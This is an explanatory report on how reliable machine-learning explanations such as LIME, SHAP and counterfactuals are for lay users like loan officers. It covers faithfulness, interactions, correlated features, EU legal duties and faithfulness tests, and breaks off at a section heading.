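# How reliable explanations of machine learning models are for the people who use them, and how presentation affects them

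## What it means for an explanation of a model to be reliable

A machine learning model is a computer program that uses patterns extracted from past cases to turn inputs, called features, into a prediction. In lending, the features might include the applicant's income and the number of payments missed last year. Many models combine their features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the program, and researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods to explain why a model produced a particular output. The people who receive these explanations are often not engineers. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) list doctors, judges, drivers and bankers among them, and object that most research at the time served developers instead.

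A loan officer opens an application and sees a predicted 23% chance of default. A bar chart below the number shows that three missed payments raise the risk, a modest income raises it a little, and eight years in the same job lower it. The officer now has to decide whether to lend.

An explanation can fail in several ways between the model and that decision. The bars may misdescribe the model's calculation. They may describe it correctly but look so odd that the officer ignores them. The officer may mistake them for facts about borrowers in general and pass them on to the applicant as advice. Or the officer may read the chart as its designers intended and still decide no better than without it. "Reliable" could mean free of any one of these failures, so its meanings have to be separated before the evidence can be assessed.

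### Kinds of explanation

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. The loan officer's bar chart is probably one of these. An intrinsic explanation comes directly from a model designed to be readable, such as a short scoring rule that anyone can follow with simple addition. For example, a lender might add two points for each missed payment, subtract one for every five years in a job, and refuse applicants who score above five.

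Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one case, like the chart under this application. A global explanation covers the whole model, such as a ranking of the features that matter most across all applicants. Neither can replace the other, because a feature that decided one application may hardly matter in the rest.

Three forms turn up most often in this report:

- An attribution is a number that states how much one feature contributed to one prediction, such as "missed payments: +9 percentage points".
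- A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the prediction: with one missed payment instead of three, the model would have put the risk at 12%.
- A similar example is a past case close to the present one, shown together with what happened to it.

Each form of explanation leaves something out. Attributions do not show an applicant what to change. A counterfactual gives one route to a different answer when there may be dozens. A similar example does not show which similarities mattered. Jin and colleagues found twelve forms that people can read without technical training, including decision rules and background information such as the model's past performance. They classify counterfactuals as examples because a counterfactual is in effect an imaginary applicant who got the other answer.

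### Four ways to be right or wrong

Faithfulness, also called fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in splitting it into soundness, which is whether what the explanation says about the model is correct, and completeness, which is whether it covers all of the model's behaviour. For example, a chart of the top three features can be sound but far from complete.

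Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Separately, an explanation is true about the world if the pattern it describes holds among real borrowers, and it is useful if the person decides better with it than without it.

These come apart more easily than one might expect, as some invented loan cases show.

Suppose the model's prediction depends mainly on the applicant's postcode, but the explanation method attributes it to missed payments, which are common in that postcode. The loan officer finds the chart convincing, and missed payments do go with default. After seeing the chart, the officer checks the payment record and makes the right decision. The explanation is wrong only about how the model made its prediction, and this error does no harm until someone with no missed payments applies from the same postcode.

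Suppose a lender offers small emergency loans, and high income raises the predicted risk. The chart shows this accurately, and the pattern is real, because people on large salaries seldom need such a loan unless something has gone badly wrong. Seeing the bar helps an officer make a better decision if it leads them to ask why the applicant needs the money. But the bar looks like a bug, and many officers would report it as one.

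An explanation can also be right about the model but wrong about the borrowers. Suppose the main employer near a branch shut down some years ago and defaults rose. The model's training records include those years, so the chart correctly shows "this branch" as a reason for the model's high risk estimate. The officer remembers the closure and finds the reason sensible. But the employer has since reopened, and people in the town now repay as well as anyone else. The explanation is false about today's borrowers, but it is useful because the officer can see what to discount.

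A lack of usefulness is the hardest failure to notice in an explanation. Suppose a chart explains a loan applicant's score by listing low income and three missed payments. The model used both factors, both predict default, and nobody would dispute them, but the officer can already see them on the first page of the application form. If the bank recorded the missed payments by mistake, the chart doesn't help the officer find out, and the decision is the same as it would have been with the score alone.

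How useful an explanation is also depends on who is asking. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that values houses. A seller wants to know what would raise the price, while an estate agent wants to know why the model's figure differs from their own. A chart that helps one of them a lot could help the other very little.

Research papers do not always use distinct terms for these senses. Ragodos and colleagues mention in a footnote that they use "faithfulness" for agreement with the real world, while most machine learning papers use it for agreement with the model. A reader who reads that a method is "faithful" has to check what the authors compared it with.

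### Attributions mistaken for facts about the world

Professionals often confuse the model with the world. Ragodos and colleagues went through more than 700 business research papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME, the two most popular attribution methods, and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. In 42% of those 150, the researchers used the attributions to draw conclusions about the data, such as that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome, that one feature matters more than another, or that a few features matter most. Examples include papers on what smartphone buyers prefer and what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. Of the 150 papers, 109 had appeared in journals that Ragodos and colleagues counted as top journals.

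We can rely on such a conclusion only if the model has captured the real relationship and the explanation describes the model correctly. Ragodos and colleagues tested both conditions together on simulated data, for which they had set the true effect of every feature. They kept the true relationships linear, the easiest case, and checked whether the attributions gave the right sign, the right ranking and the right set of most important features. SHAP and LIME attributions typically didn't match the true effects, often even in sign, and became less accurate as the number of features grew. The mismatch persisted even when the model predicted well and the features were independent of one another.

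For SHAP the reason is arithmetic. Its attributions measure what follows from a feature's value differing from the average, so they mix the effect of the feature with the position of the applicant. In a linear model with independent features, the attribution works out as

attribution = effect per unit × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose each extra €1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk of default by 0.2 percentage points, and the average income in the background data (the reference cases for the comparison) is €40,000. An applicant on €30,000 gets an income attribution of −0.2 × (30 − 40) = +2 points, an applicant on €55,000 gets −3, and an applicant on €40,000 gets zero. Income has the same effect on the prediction in all three cases, but someone who reads each applicant's chart as showing the general effect of income would conclude that income raises risk in the first case,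 lowers it in the second, and makes no difference in the third. If incomes are spread evenly around the average, that reading gets the sign wrong for about half of applicants.

The attribution "This applicant's income put them two points above the average applicant" is still a correct statement about the model. Readers go wrong when they take it as a statement about income itself. So, at least for SHAP, the study is better evidence that readers misinterpret the attributions than that the method is broken.

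Ragodos and colleagues found that dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average narrows the gap, as the formula suggests it should, and so does averaging the explanations of several accurate models. Combining SHAP with LIME did not help. No remedy closed the gap completely. They advise using attributions as a source of hypotheses and testing these by other means. Loan officers can rarely run such tests, which is a good reason not to present a bar on the chart to applicants as a fact about how credit works.

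### Trust and reliance

Even when an explanation is faithful and the user understands it, it affects a decision only through what the user then does. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the model's advice. Overreliance, which they call overtrust, means following advice that is wrong. They call the opposite error, rejecting advice that is right, disuse. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

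How much people trust a system is a poor guide to whether they should rely on it, and they often trust systems they should not. Trust varies with the system's performance, but also with the person's expertise, personality and culture, and with how risky the situation feels.

Many XAI studies have assumed that explanations should raise trust, but the evidence Visser and colleagues reviewed on whether they do was mixed. The assumption is also odd, because an explanation can reveal that a prediction rests on something absurd, and trust in that prediction should then fall. A study that counts higher trust as success would rate such an explanation poorly even though it was useful. Visser and colleagues propose treating distrust as a separate dimension, so that a person can have high trust and high distrust at once. For example, an officer might use the score on most files and still check each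 one for reasons to overrule it.

### Legal duties to explain

In Europe the applicant may have a legal right to the explanation, so a bad one can break the law as well as mislead. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The Vienna court that heard her case considered that the information the agency later gave her showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the profile behind the refusal. This is, in effect, a complaint that the explanation was not faithful to the assessment.

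On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, may be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the protected information to the court or regulator, which then weighs the interests on each side.

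The GDPR right is in force. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* that a draft from the EU's member governments appeared to drop a proposed rewrite of the article on automated decisions. But the ruling covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a loan decision may fall outside it if a loan officer really weighs the application.

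The EU's AI Act does not have that limit. Under *Article 86* (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk), a person affected by a significant decision that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The parts of the Act that lawmakers did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), does not list Article 86 among the postponed parts. However, under the same law, the rules that classify these systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is among the uses affected (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*,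 2026).

Lenders face a more direct duty under the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states apply through national law. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives its date as 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness check involves automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the check. Because the check only has to involve automated processing, not rely solely on it, the duty remains even when a loan officer comes between the score and the applicant.

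## How post hoc methods compute an explanation, and what they lose when inputs interact

None of these laws specifies how to compute the explanation. A lender with a complex model will probably use a post hoc method, and the best known are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search. All three can work without anyone reading the model's code. A program feeds the model altered versions of the application, records the scores, and condenses them into a summary short enough for a loan officer to read.

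When LIME and SHAP condense a model's behavior into an explanation, they mainly lose information about interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A chart with one bar per feature has no bar for a combination, so it can show the combination's effect only as part of the individual features' bars.

### LIME: a small model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model may be far too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply near one applicant, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres. LIME builds a simple model of that short stretch:

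1. Make a few thousand altered copies of the case. Each copy keeps some of the original's features and drops or replaces the rest. For a text this means deleting words, and for an image it means greying out patches.
2. Run the original model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets.
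4. Pick a handful of features and fit a linear model to the weighted outputs by least squares. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that LIME can reveal a flaw that a classifier's accuracy hides. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. But for one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the main reasons for the prediction, and none of these words has anything to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

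LIME also loses information in the linear fit. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the small model reproduces the original model's outputs on the copies, and showing that figure to the user. It would be a sensible addition to a loan officer's screen, because the bars deserve less attention when the small model reproduces the scores badly.

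### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

LIME explains a prediction with a constant plus one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found that five other methods produced explanations of the same form, and proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as the right way to choose the numbers. SHAP uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for fairly dividing a team's earnings among members who contribute different amounts depending on who else is there. SHAP treats the features as the team and the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction as the earnings.

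Suppose an officer knows nothing about an applicant. The best guess at the model's output is then its average over all applicants, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. Now reveal the applicant's features one at a time, and note how far the expected output moves each time. Once every feature is known, the expected output is simply the model's output for this applicant. The moves therefore add up to the prediction minus the average, whatever the order. The size of each move can depend on the order, though, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. As a formula:

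φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, M is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, so the right-hand bracket is the change in expected output from revealing i just after S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features and one of them in S, this share is 1! × 1! / 3!, or one order in six.

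Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a given v, only this formula has all three of the following properties. The attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. LIME can violate the first and third properties because it sets its weights by rule of thumb. Kernel SHAP uses a particular set of weights that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values. A shortcut like this is necessary because 20 features already form more than a million sets.

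It is harder to define what it means to leave a feature out. A loan model, for example, usually can't run without a value for income. SHAP software typically substitutes the incomes of other people from the background data, runs the model on each version, and averages the outputs. Every attribution is therefore a comparison with those people, and it changes if the reference group changes. Hwang, Bell and colleagues found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) that merely grouping ages into bands can also change an attribution.

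### Counterfactual search

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations instead of an account of how the model works. To find one, a program searches for an imaginary applicant who gets the desired score and differs as little as possible from the real one. Searching from several random starting points can produce several counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set will often help more than the single closest one.

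"As little as possible" needs a way to compare a change in income with a change in age. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by the feature's typical spread and adding up the results:

distance = Σ |change in feature k| / (median absolute deviation of feature k)

This puts a smaller penalty on changes to features that vary a lot between people. It also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the statement short.

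The choice of distance strongly affects the counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. With the distance above, the grade averages stayed the same and only the exam scores changed, except that the counterfactuals for the two black students also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network depended on race even though no one had tested for it.

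A search like this treats the features as independent, so it may suggest a much higher income with the same job and hours. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and because one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people spot errors in their records, which doesn't require a causal model. For example, a counterfactual that mentioned wrongly recorded missed payments would alert the applicant to the error.

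### Three small models

Take an applicant with a steady income and no arrears. Both are yes/no inputs, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Among applicants in general each input is 1 half of the time, independently of the other. Three lenders use different models, in which a higher output is better for the applicant:

- Model A outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0.
- Model B outputs 0.75 × (steady income) + 0.75 × (no arrears) − 0.5.
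- Model C outputs 1 if either input is 1, and otherwise 0.

All of the models output 1 for our applicant. For Model A, the base value is 0.25, because one applicant in four has both inputs at 1. Learning that the applicant has a steady income raises the expected output to 0.5, and then learning that there are no arrears raises it to 1. Each input therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, and its attribution is the average, 0.375. The base value and the two attributions add up to the model's output, 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.

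Model B also has a base value of 0.25, and each input moves the expected output by 0.375, whichever input comes first. Its SHAP chart is therefore identical to Model A's.

| | Base value | SHAP for each input | Output now | Output after losing one input | Output after losing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Model C | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

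If the applicant lost the steady income, the output would fall to 0 under Model A but only to 0.25 under Model B. A lender that approves anyone above 0.2 would then refuse the applicant under Model A and approve them under Model B, but the officer could not tell from the chart which model was in use. Under Model C, each input gets an attribution of 0.125, yet losing either one would not change the output, because the other is enough on its own.

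The difference between Models A and B disappears when SHAP divides up the interaction. Under Model A, this applicant's score differs from the average by 0.75, and 0.25 of that comes from having both inputs at once. The Shapley value splits such a joint effect equally among the features involved, so each bar includes 0.125 from the interaction, which the reader can't tell from the rest. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) also singles out this equal split as uninformative.

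LIME treats the same models differently but is no more reliable. Suppose it tries each of the four possible combinations once, and halves a copy's weight for every input that differs from the applicant's. Its coefficients are then 0.67 per input for Model A, 0.75 for B and 0.33 for C. The user sets the width, which controls how quickly the weights fall, and this setting determines which models look alike. If all four copies count equally, A and C both get 0.5, although losing one input makes the application fail under A and has no effect under C.

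Counterfactuals preserve more here. If approval requires an output of at least 0.5, the smallest change that would lead to rejection is to one input under A and B, and to both inputs under C. This distinguishes C from the other two, but A can be told from B only if the lender also shows the new score.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reports that the known problems with SHAP occur in models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, and even in perfectly smooth ones, as well as in models that jump between 0 and 1. The problems also extend beyond toy examples. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, compared several methods' explanations with the features' true contributions in thousands of synthetic models. SHAP did best, but all the methods began to fail as interactions became more numerous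 and involved more features.

### When the inputs are correlated

The two inputs in the example were independent, but real features rarely are. For instance, older applicants have usually been in their jobs longer. When features are correlated, the attributions depend on how SHAP fills in the features it leaves out.

The marginal treatment, also called interventional, takes the missing values from everyone in the background data. The conditional treatment, also called observational, takes them only from people who match the applicant on the features already revealed. If the revealed feature is an age of 22, the marginal treatment will include values from people with thirty years in the same job, and the conditional treatment won't. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, points out that the two agree only when the features are independent.

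Marginal filling makes the model score applicants who could not exist. The training data include nobody like them, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated features in which a good part of the cases needed for the marginal average lie well outside the training data.

Conditional filling can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has a yes/no example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose a model outputs 1 for the half of applicants who have a steady income and 0 for the rest. The bank also records whether they have a savings account, which matches the income answer nine times out of ten. For an applicant with both, marginal SHAP assigns +0.5 to income and 0 to the savings account. Conditional SHAP assigns +0.3 and +0.2, even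 though closing the account would not change the model's output. The account gets credit because knowing about it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that either treatment can be right, depending on the purpose. Marginal attributions are true to the model, so they suit an applicant who wants to know how a particular lender reached their score. A scientist who uses the model to study the world is better served by conditional attributions, which are true to the data.

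Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of attribution on a case of each sort. For lending, they trained a simple linear model on a large set of peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset up to ten of them to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from marginal attributions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it follows almost from the definition, as they more or less say. For a linear model, marginal attributions follow the formula in the previous section, so a marginal ranking starts with the features whose resetting changes the score most.

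In a biology example, Chen and colleagues took real gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model used only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional attributions spread the credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal attributions did. But marginal attributions also reflected the correlations better when Chen and colleagues used a type of model that spreads credit across correlated genes itself. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the explanation method.

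Giving credit to unused features may also help detect proxies. In the same work, a model that predicted five-year mortality had no access to body mass index, but conditional SHAP still gave the index some importance because it was correlated with features the model did use. A lender that had removed ethnicity from its model could use conditional SHAP to check whether postcode was acting as a proxy for it, though Chen and colleagues concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

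The marginal version suits a loan officer or an applicant better, and it's probably the one they will get. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but to make it practical to compute, they allowed an approximation that treats features as independent, which gives the marginal version. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional values, reports that the marginal version is still widely used because it is simpler to compute, and warns that it misleads when features depend strongly on each other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), however, calls the conditional version standard, and looks for better ways to estimate it with large pretrained models for tables. Because both versions are called SHAP, a chart with only that label could show either one.

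### The impossibility theorem

Models A and B are a hand-picked pair, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) that such pairs exist very widely. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline, and linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

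Suppose a model's only input is income, its average score is 0.5, and an applicant on €40,000 scores 0.7. Relative to that average, a complete method has to attribute +0.2 to income, because there is no other feature to share the difference. But the score could be either rising or falling with income at €40,000, since the curve can be adjusted at other incomes to keep the average at 0.5. The attribution is +0.2 in both cases, even though the applicant should get opposite advice.

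The general result is that, in the worst case, no rule for inferring the model's nearby behaviour from the attributions can beat random guessing. One such rule is "income has a positive bar, so a higher income would help". If a rule like this is right for 80% of the models in which more income helps, it will be wrong for at least 80% of those in which it doesn't.

The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The features must be continuous, so that the model can vary around the applicant, and the class of possible models must be moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and for them the sign of a coefficient can be recovered from the attribution and the applicant's position relative to the average.

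The theorem is about worst cases, so it doesn't show that a given lender's SHAP charts are uninformative, only that the charts alone can't rule this out. Gradients, the model's slopes at the applicant's exact inputs, still correctly describe the effect of very small changes. Anyone who can query the model can also find out whether more income would help this applicant by running it again with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question first, because repeated queries aimed at that question can do better than elaborate attribution methods.

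The theorem applies to SHAP because SHAP meets both of the theorem's requirements. Sarpong and Commey misreport the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Whether SHAP answers the wrong question

Defenders of SHAP can accept all of this. They take a Shapley value to be the average amount by which learning an input's value moves the expected output, not a forecast of what happens when that input alone changes. By that definition, 0.375 is correct for Model A. Sarpong and Commey take a similar position. They write that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two attribution methods is correct, since each follows from its own assumptions. They want researchers to publish those assumptions with the chart, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

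Christoph Molnar's defence, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, is more practical. For linear models, and for models that add up a separate curve for each feature, a plot of SHAP values against the feature's values reproduces the slope or the curve. Molnar grants that interactions make the plot "a bit tricky" to read, but finds that in practice different explanation methods applied to the same model usually give a coherent picture. Molnar calls this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns someone who can compare several methods and plot them across a whole dataset, while a loan officer sees one chart for one applicant.

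Critics disagree about what is wrong with Shapley-value explanations. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to the whole approach because dividing a team's earnings is a different problem from explaining a prediction, and the solution to one needn't suit the other. They would keep Shapley values only for narrow uses where the numbers have a clear meaning. *The Explanation Game* (2025) objects to the choice of v(S), the rule that assigns a value to the model's output when only some features are known. It rejects existing versions of SHAP where rigour matters, but keeps the Shapley formula and proposes a different v.

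In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat an explanation as a statistic, a number that summarises something complicated. They ask whether it has an interpretation, meaning a clear link to a question that people have. A counterfactual has one, because it answers "what would need to change to get a different prediction?", though only for one person. Attributions are supposed to show which features were important, but different methods give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

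Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof fixes the formula only after someone has chosen the value function v, and marginal and conditional SHAP use different choices of v. Bordt and colleagues allow for arguments of this type, where one lists the properties a concept should have and shows that only one formula has them, but this proof doesn't show which version of SHAP is right.

So the defence works for a statistician who has the definition in mind, but it does little for a loan officer who wonders whether the arrears on file are a mistake and what the score would be without them. The officer is asking about the effect of changing one input. Few loan officers want to know the average effect of learning facts about a customer in random order.

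### Giving the interaction its own number

The most direct repair is to report the joint effect separately. For two features, the Shapley interaction index is

interaction = v(both known) − v(only the first) − v(only the second) + v(neither)

For Model A this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = +0.25, so the inputs reinforce each other. For Model B it is 0. For Model C it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, because each input makes the other redundant. An extension called n-Shapley values subtracts the shared part from the individual scores, so that everything still adds up to the prediction minus the average:

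| | Steady income | No arrears | Both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Model C | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The three models now have three different explanations, but the explanations are longer. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a chart with a bar for each would be too long to be useful.

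Recent theoretical work has mostly focused on how much computation these numbers take, and it does not make the results easier for a lay person to read. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) gives a fast exact method for a causal version of Shapley values and extends it to interactions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) computes the interactions from a stand-in model and, where needed, corrects them with estimates of the remaining error. One of its examples is a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, where single-feature scores miss the match between a patch of the image and a piece of the text. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but give every set S the same weight; the two are equal when there are only two features.

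Other methods still give one number per feature but change what it measures. *Aumann-SHAP* splits the move from one case to another into many small steps and allocates the joint effect step by step, so the effect is not automatically divided equally. This would not help with Model A, because yes/no inputs have no intermediate steps. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) chooses the background data so that the attributions can be read counterfactually, as a comparison with cases that got the other answer.

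Another approach is to score features in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature its own score fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and then shows that scores for whole groups can succeed. A lender's chart, for example, might show one bar for everything to do with employment.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) draws interactions instead of scoring them, by adding features to a line chart one at a time. Its running example is a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. The first line shows the average prediction for each hour of the day, with peaks at rush hour. To examine a prediction for a winter weekend, the user adds "weekend" and gets a second line, computed only from weekends, with a single peak in the afternoon. Adding "winter" gives a third line, and shading marks what each addition changed.

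This would work well on the three small models. The plot would have steady income on the horizontal axis, with one line for the average output across all applicants and a second for only those without arrears. Under Model A, the first line rises by 0.5 and the second by 1. Under Model B, both rise by 0.75, so they are parallel. Under Model C, the first rises by 0.5 and the second is flat.

FINCH uses only real cases, so it never gives the model an impossible combination such as July and winter. For each line, it takes the 5% of cases most similar to the one being explained on the chosen features, with a minimum of 50, plus any that are nearly identical. For an unusual applicant, some of those 50 may not be very similar, and the tool displays their spread so that the user can judge. Because FINCH averages over real cases, a feature that the model ignores can appear to matter if it is correlated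 with one the model uses, as with conditional SHAP. Kleinau and colleagues designed the tool for machine learning experts and tested it with them. A loan officer with many applications to review would first have to decide which features to add and in what order.

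## How faithfulness is tested without people

The three small models in the previous section had two inputs each, so anyone could check an explanation against the arithmetic. A lender's real model may have hundreds of inputs, and nobody has a list of the true reasons for its decisions. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that if we knew which inputs mattered to a model's decisions, we wouldn't need a method to estimate their importance.

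Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input, the training data or the model, and checking whether the results fit the explanation. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls it circular to judge faithfulness by asking experts whether the explanation looks right or by checking whether several methods agree. Expert approval measures plausibility, and methods can agree while all being wrong. A good score on a faithfulness test does not show that the explanation helps a person understand the model.

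### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test starts with a case and a ranking of its features from most to least important. A program replaces the features with a neutral value in that order and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the most important features first, and a quick rise in the output counts as a good score.

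The result depends on which values the test uses as neutral replacements. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points of risk for each missed payment and 0.5 for each open credit account. An applicant has one missed payment and ten accounts, while a typical applicant has no missed payments and nine accounts. If the test replaces values with zero, replacing the number of accounts lowers the score by 5 points and replacing the number of missed payments lowers it by 2, so the best ranking puts the accounts first. If the test uses typical values instead, the reductions are 0.5 and 2 points, so the best ranking puts the missed payment first.

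Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that for linear models in general, the methods that score best in a deletion test depend on the value that replaces the deleted inputs. When the test uses zeros, Integrated Gradients is among the methods with the best possible score. When it adds random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, score best. They also ran deletion tests on more than 15 methods with a standard image-recognition network and over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed a lot with the replacement value, so a researcher could choose the value that makes a favourite method win.

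Insertion gave more stable rankings, but this stability comes from a flaw in the test. Insertion starts from an image unlike anything in the training data, and Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score builds up while the image is still highly unnatural. The test therefore favours methods that quickly make the image look normal again. Replacement values that kept the images more natural were worse at removing information, and the network often made confident predictions even when these values filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues improved this trade-off by generating a replacement image suited to each network. Tests of a loan model can create similarly unnatural inputs, for example by setting an applicant's income to zero while leaving a large mortgage in place.

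### Removal with retraining

Hooker and colleagues measured how much unnatural inputs can distort a deletion test. They erased a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the strangeness of the images rather than lost information.

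A test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", erases the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from both the training and the test images, then trains a new network from scratch. The more accuracy the new network loses, the better the ranking. On three image collections, gradients, Integrated Gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only two of the methods tested, both of which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat random choice.

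Retraining creates a different problem, because the score now describes a new model. Suppose a bank records both an applicant's salary and the monthly deposits from their employer, and its model uses only the salary. A faithful explanation ranks salary first, but erasing it barely reduces the retrained model's accuracy, because the deposits contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend removing features in several stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last feature containing that information is removed.

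A method's ROAR score also depends on the shape of the areas it marks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another kind of smoothing improved it in 74. The shape of the erased area may explain this. On one image collection, a network retrained after half the pixels were erased individually at random still got 71% of images right, compared with 28% when a single random rectangle covering half the image was erased. Neither choice of pixels involved the model, so a method can score well simply by marking compact blobs.

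The test may barely distinguish between the methods on tabular data. Katakam ran it for five methods on census income and credit card default data, and the scores on each dataset differed by less than 0.01, against a baseline of about 0.4. Katakam also had to average the attributions into one ranking for the whole dataset before removing anything, so a loan officer could not have used even a clear result to judge whether the chart for a particular applicant was right.

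### Randomising the model's weights

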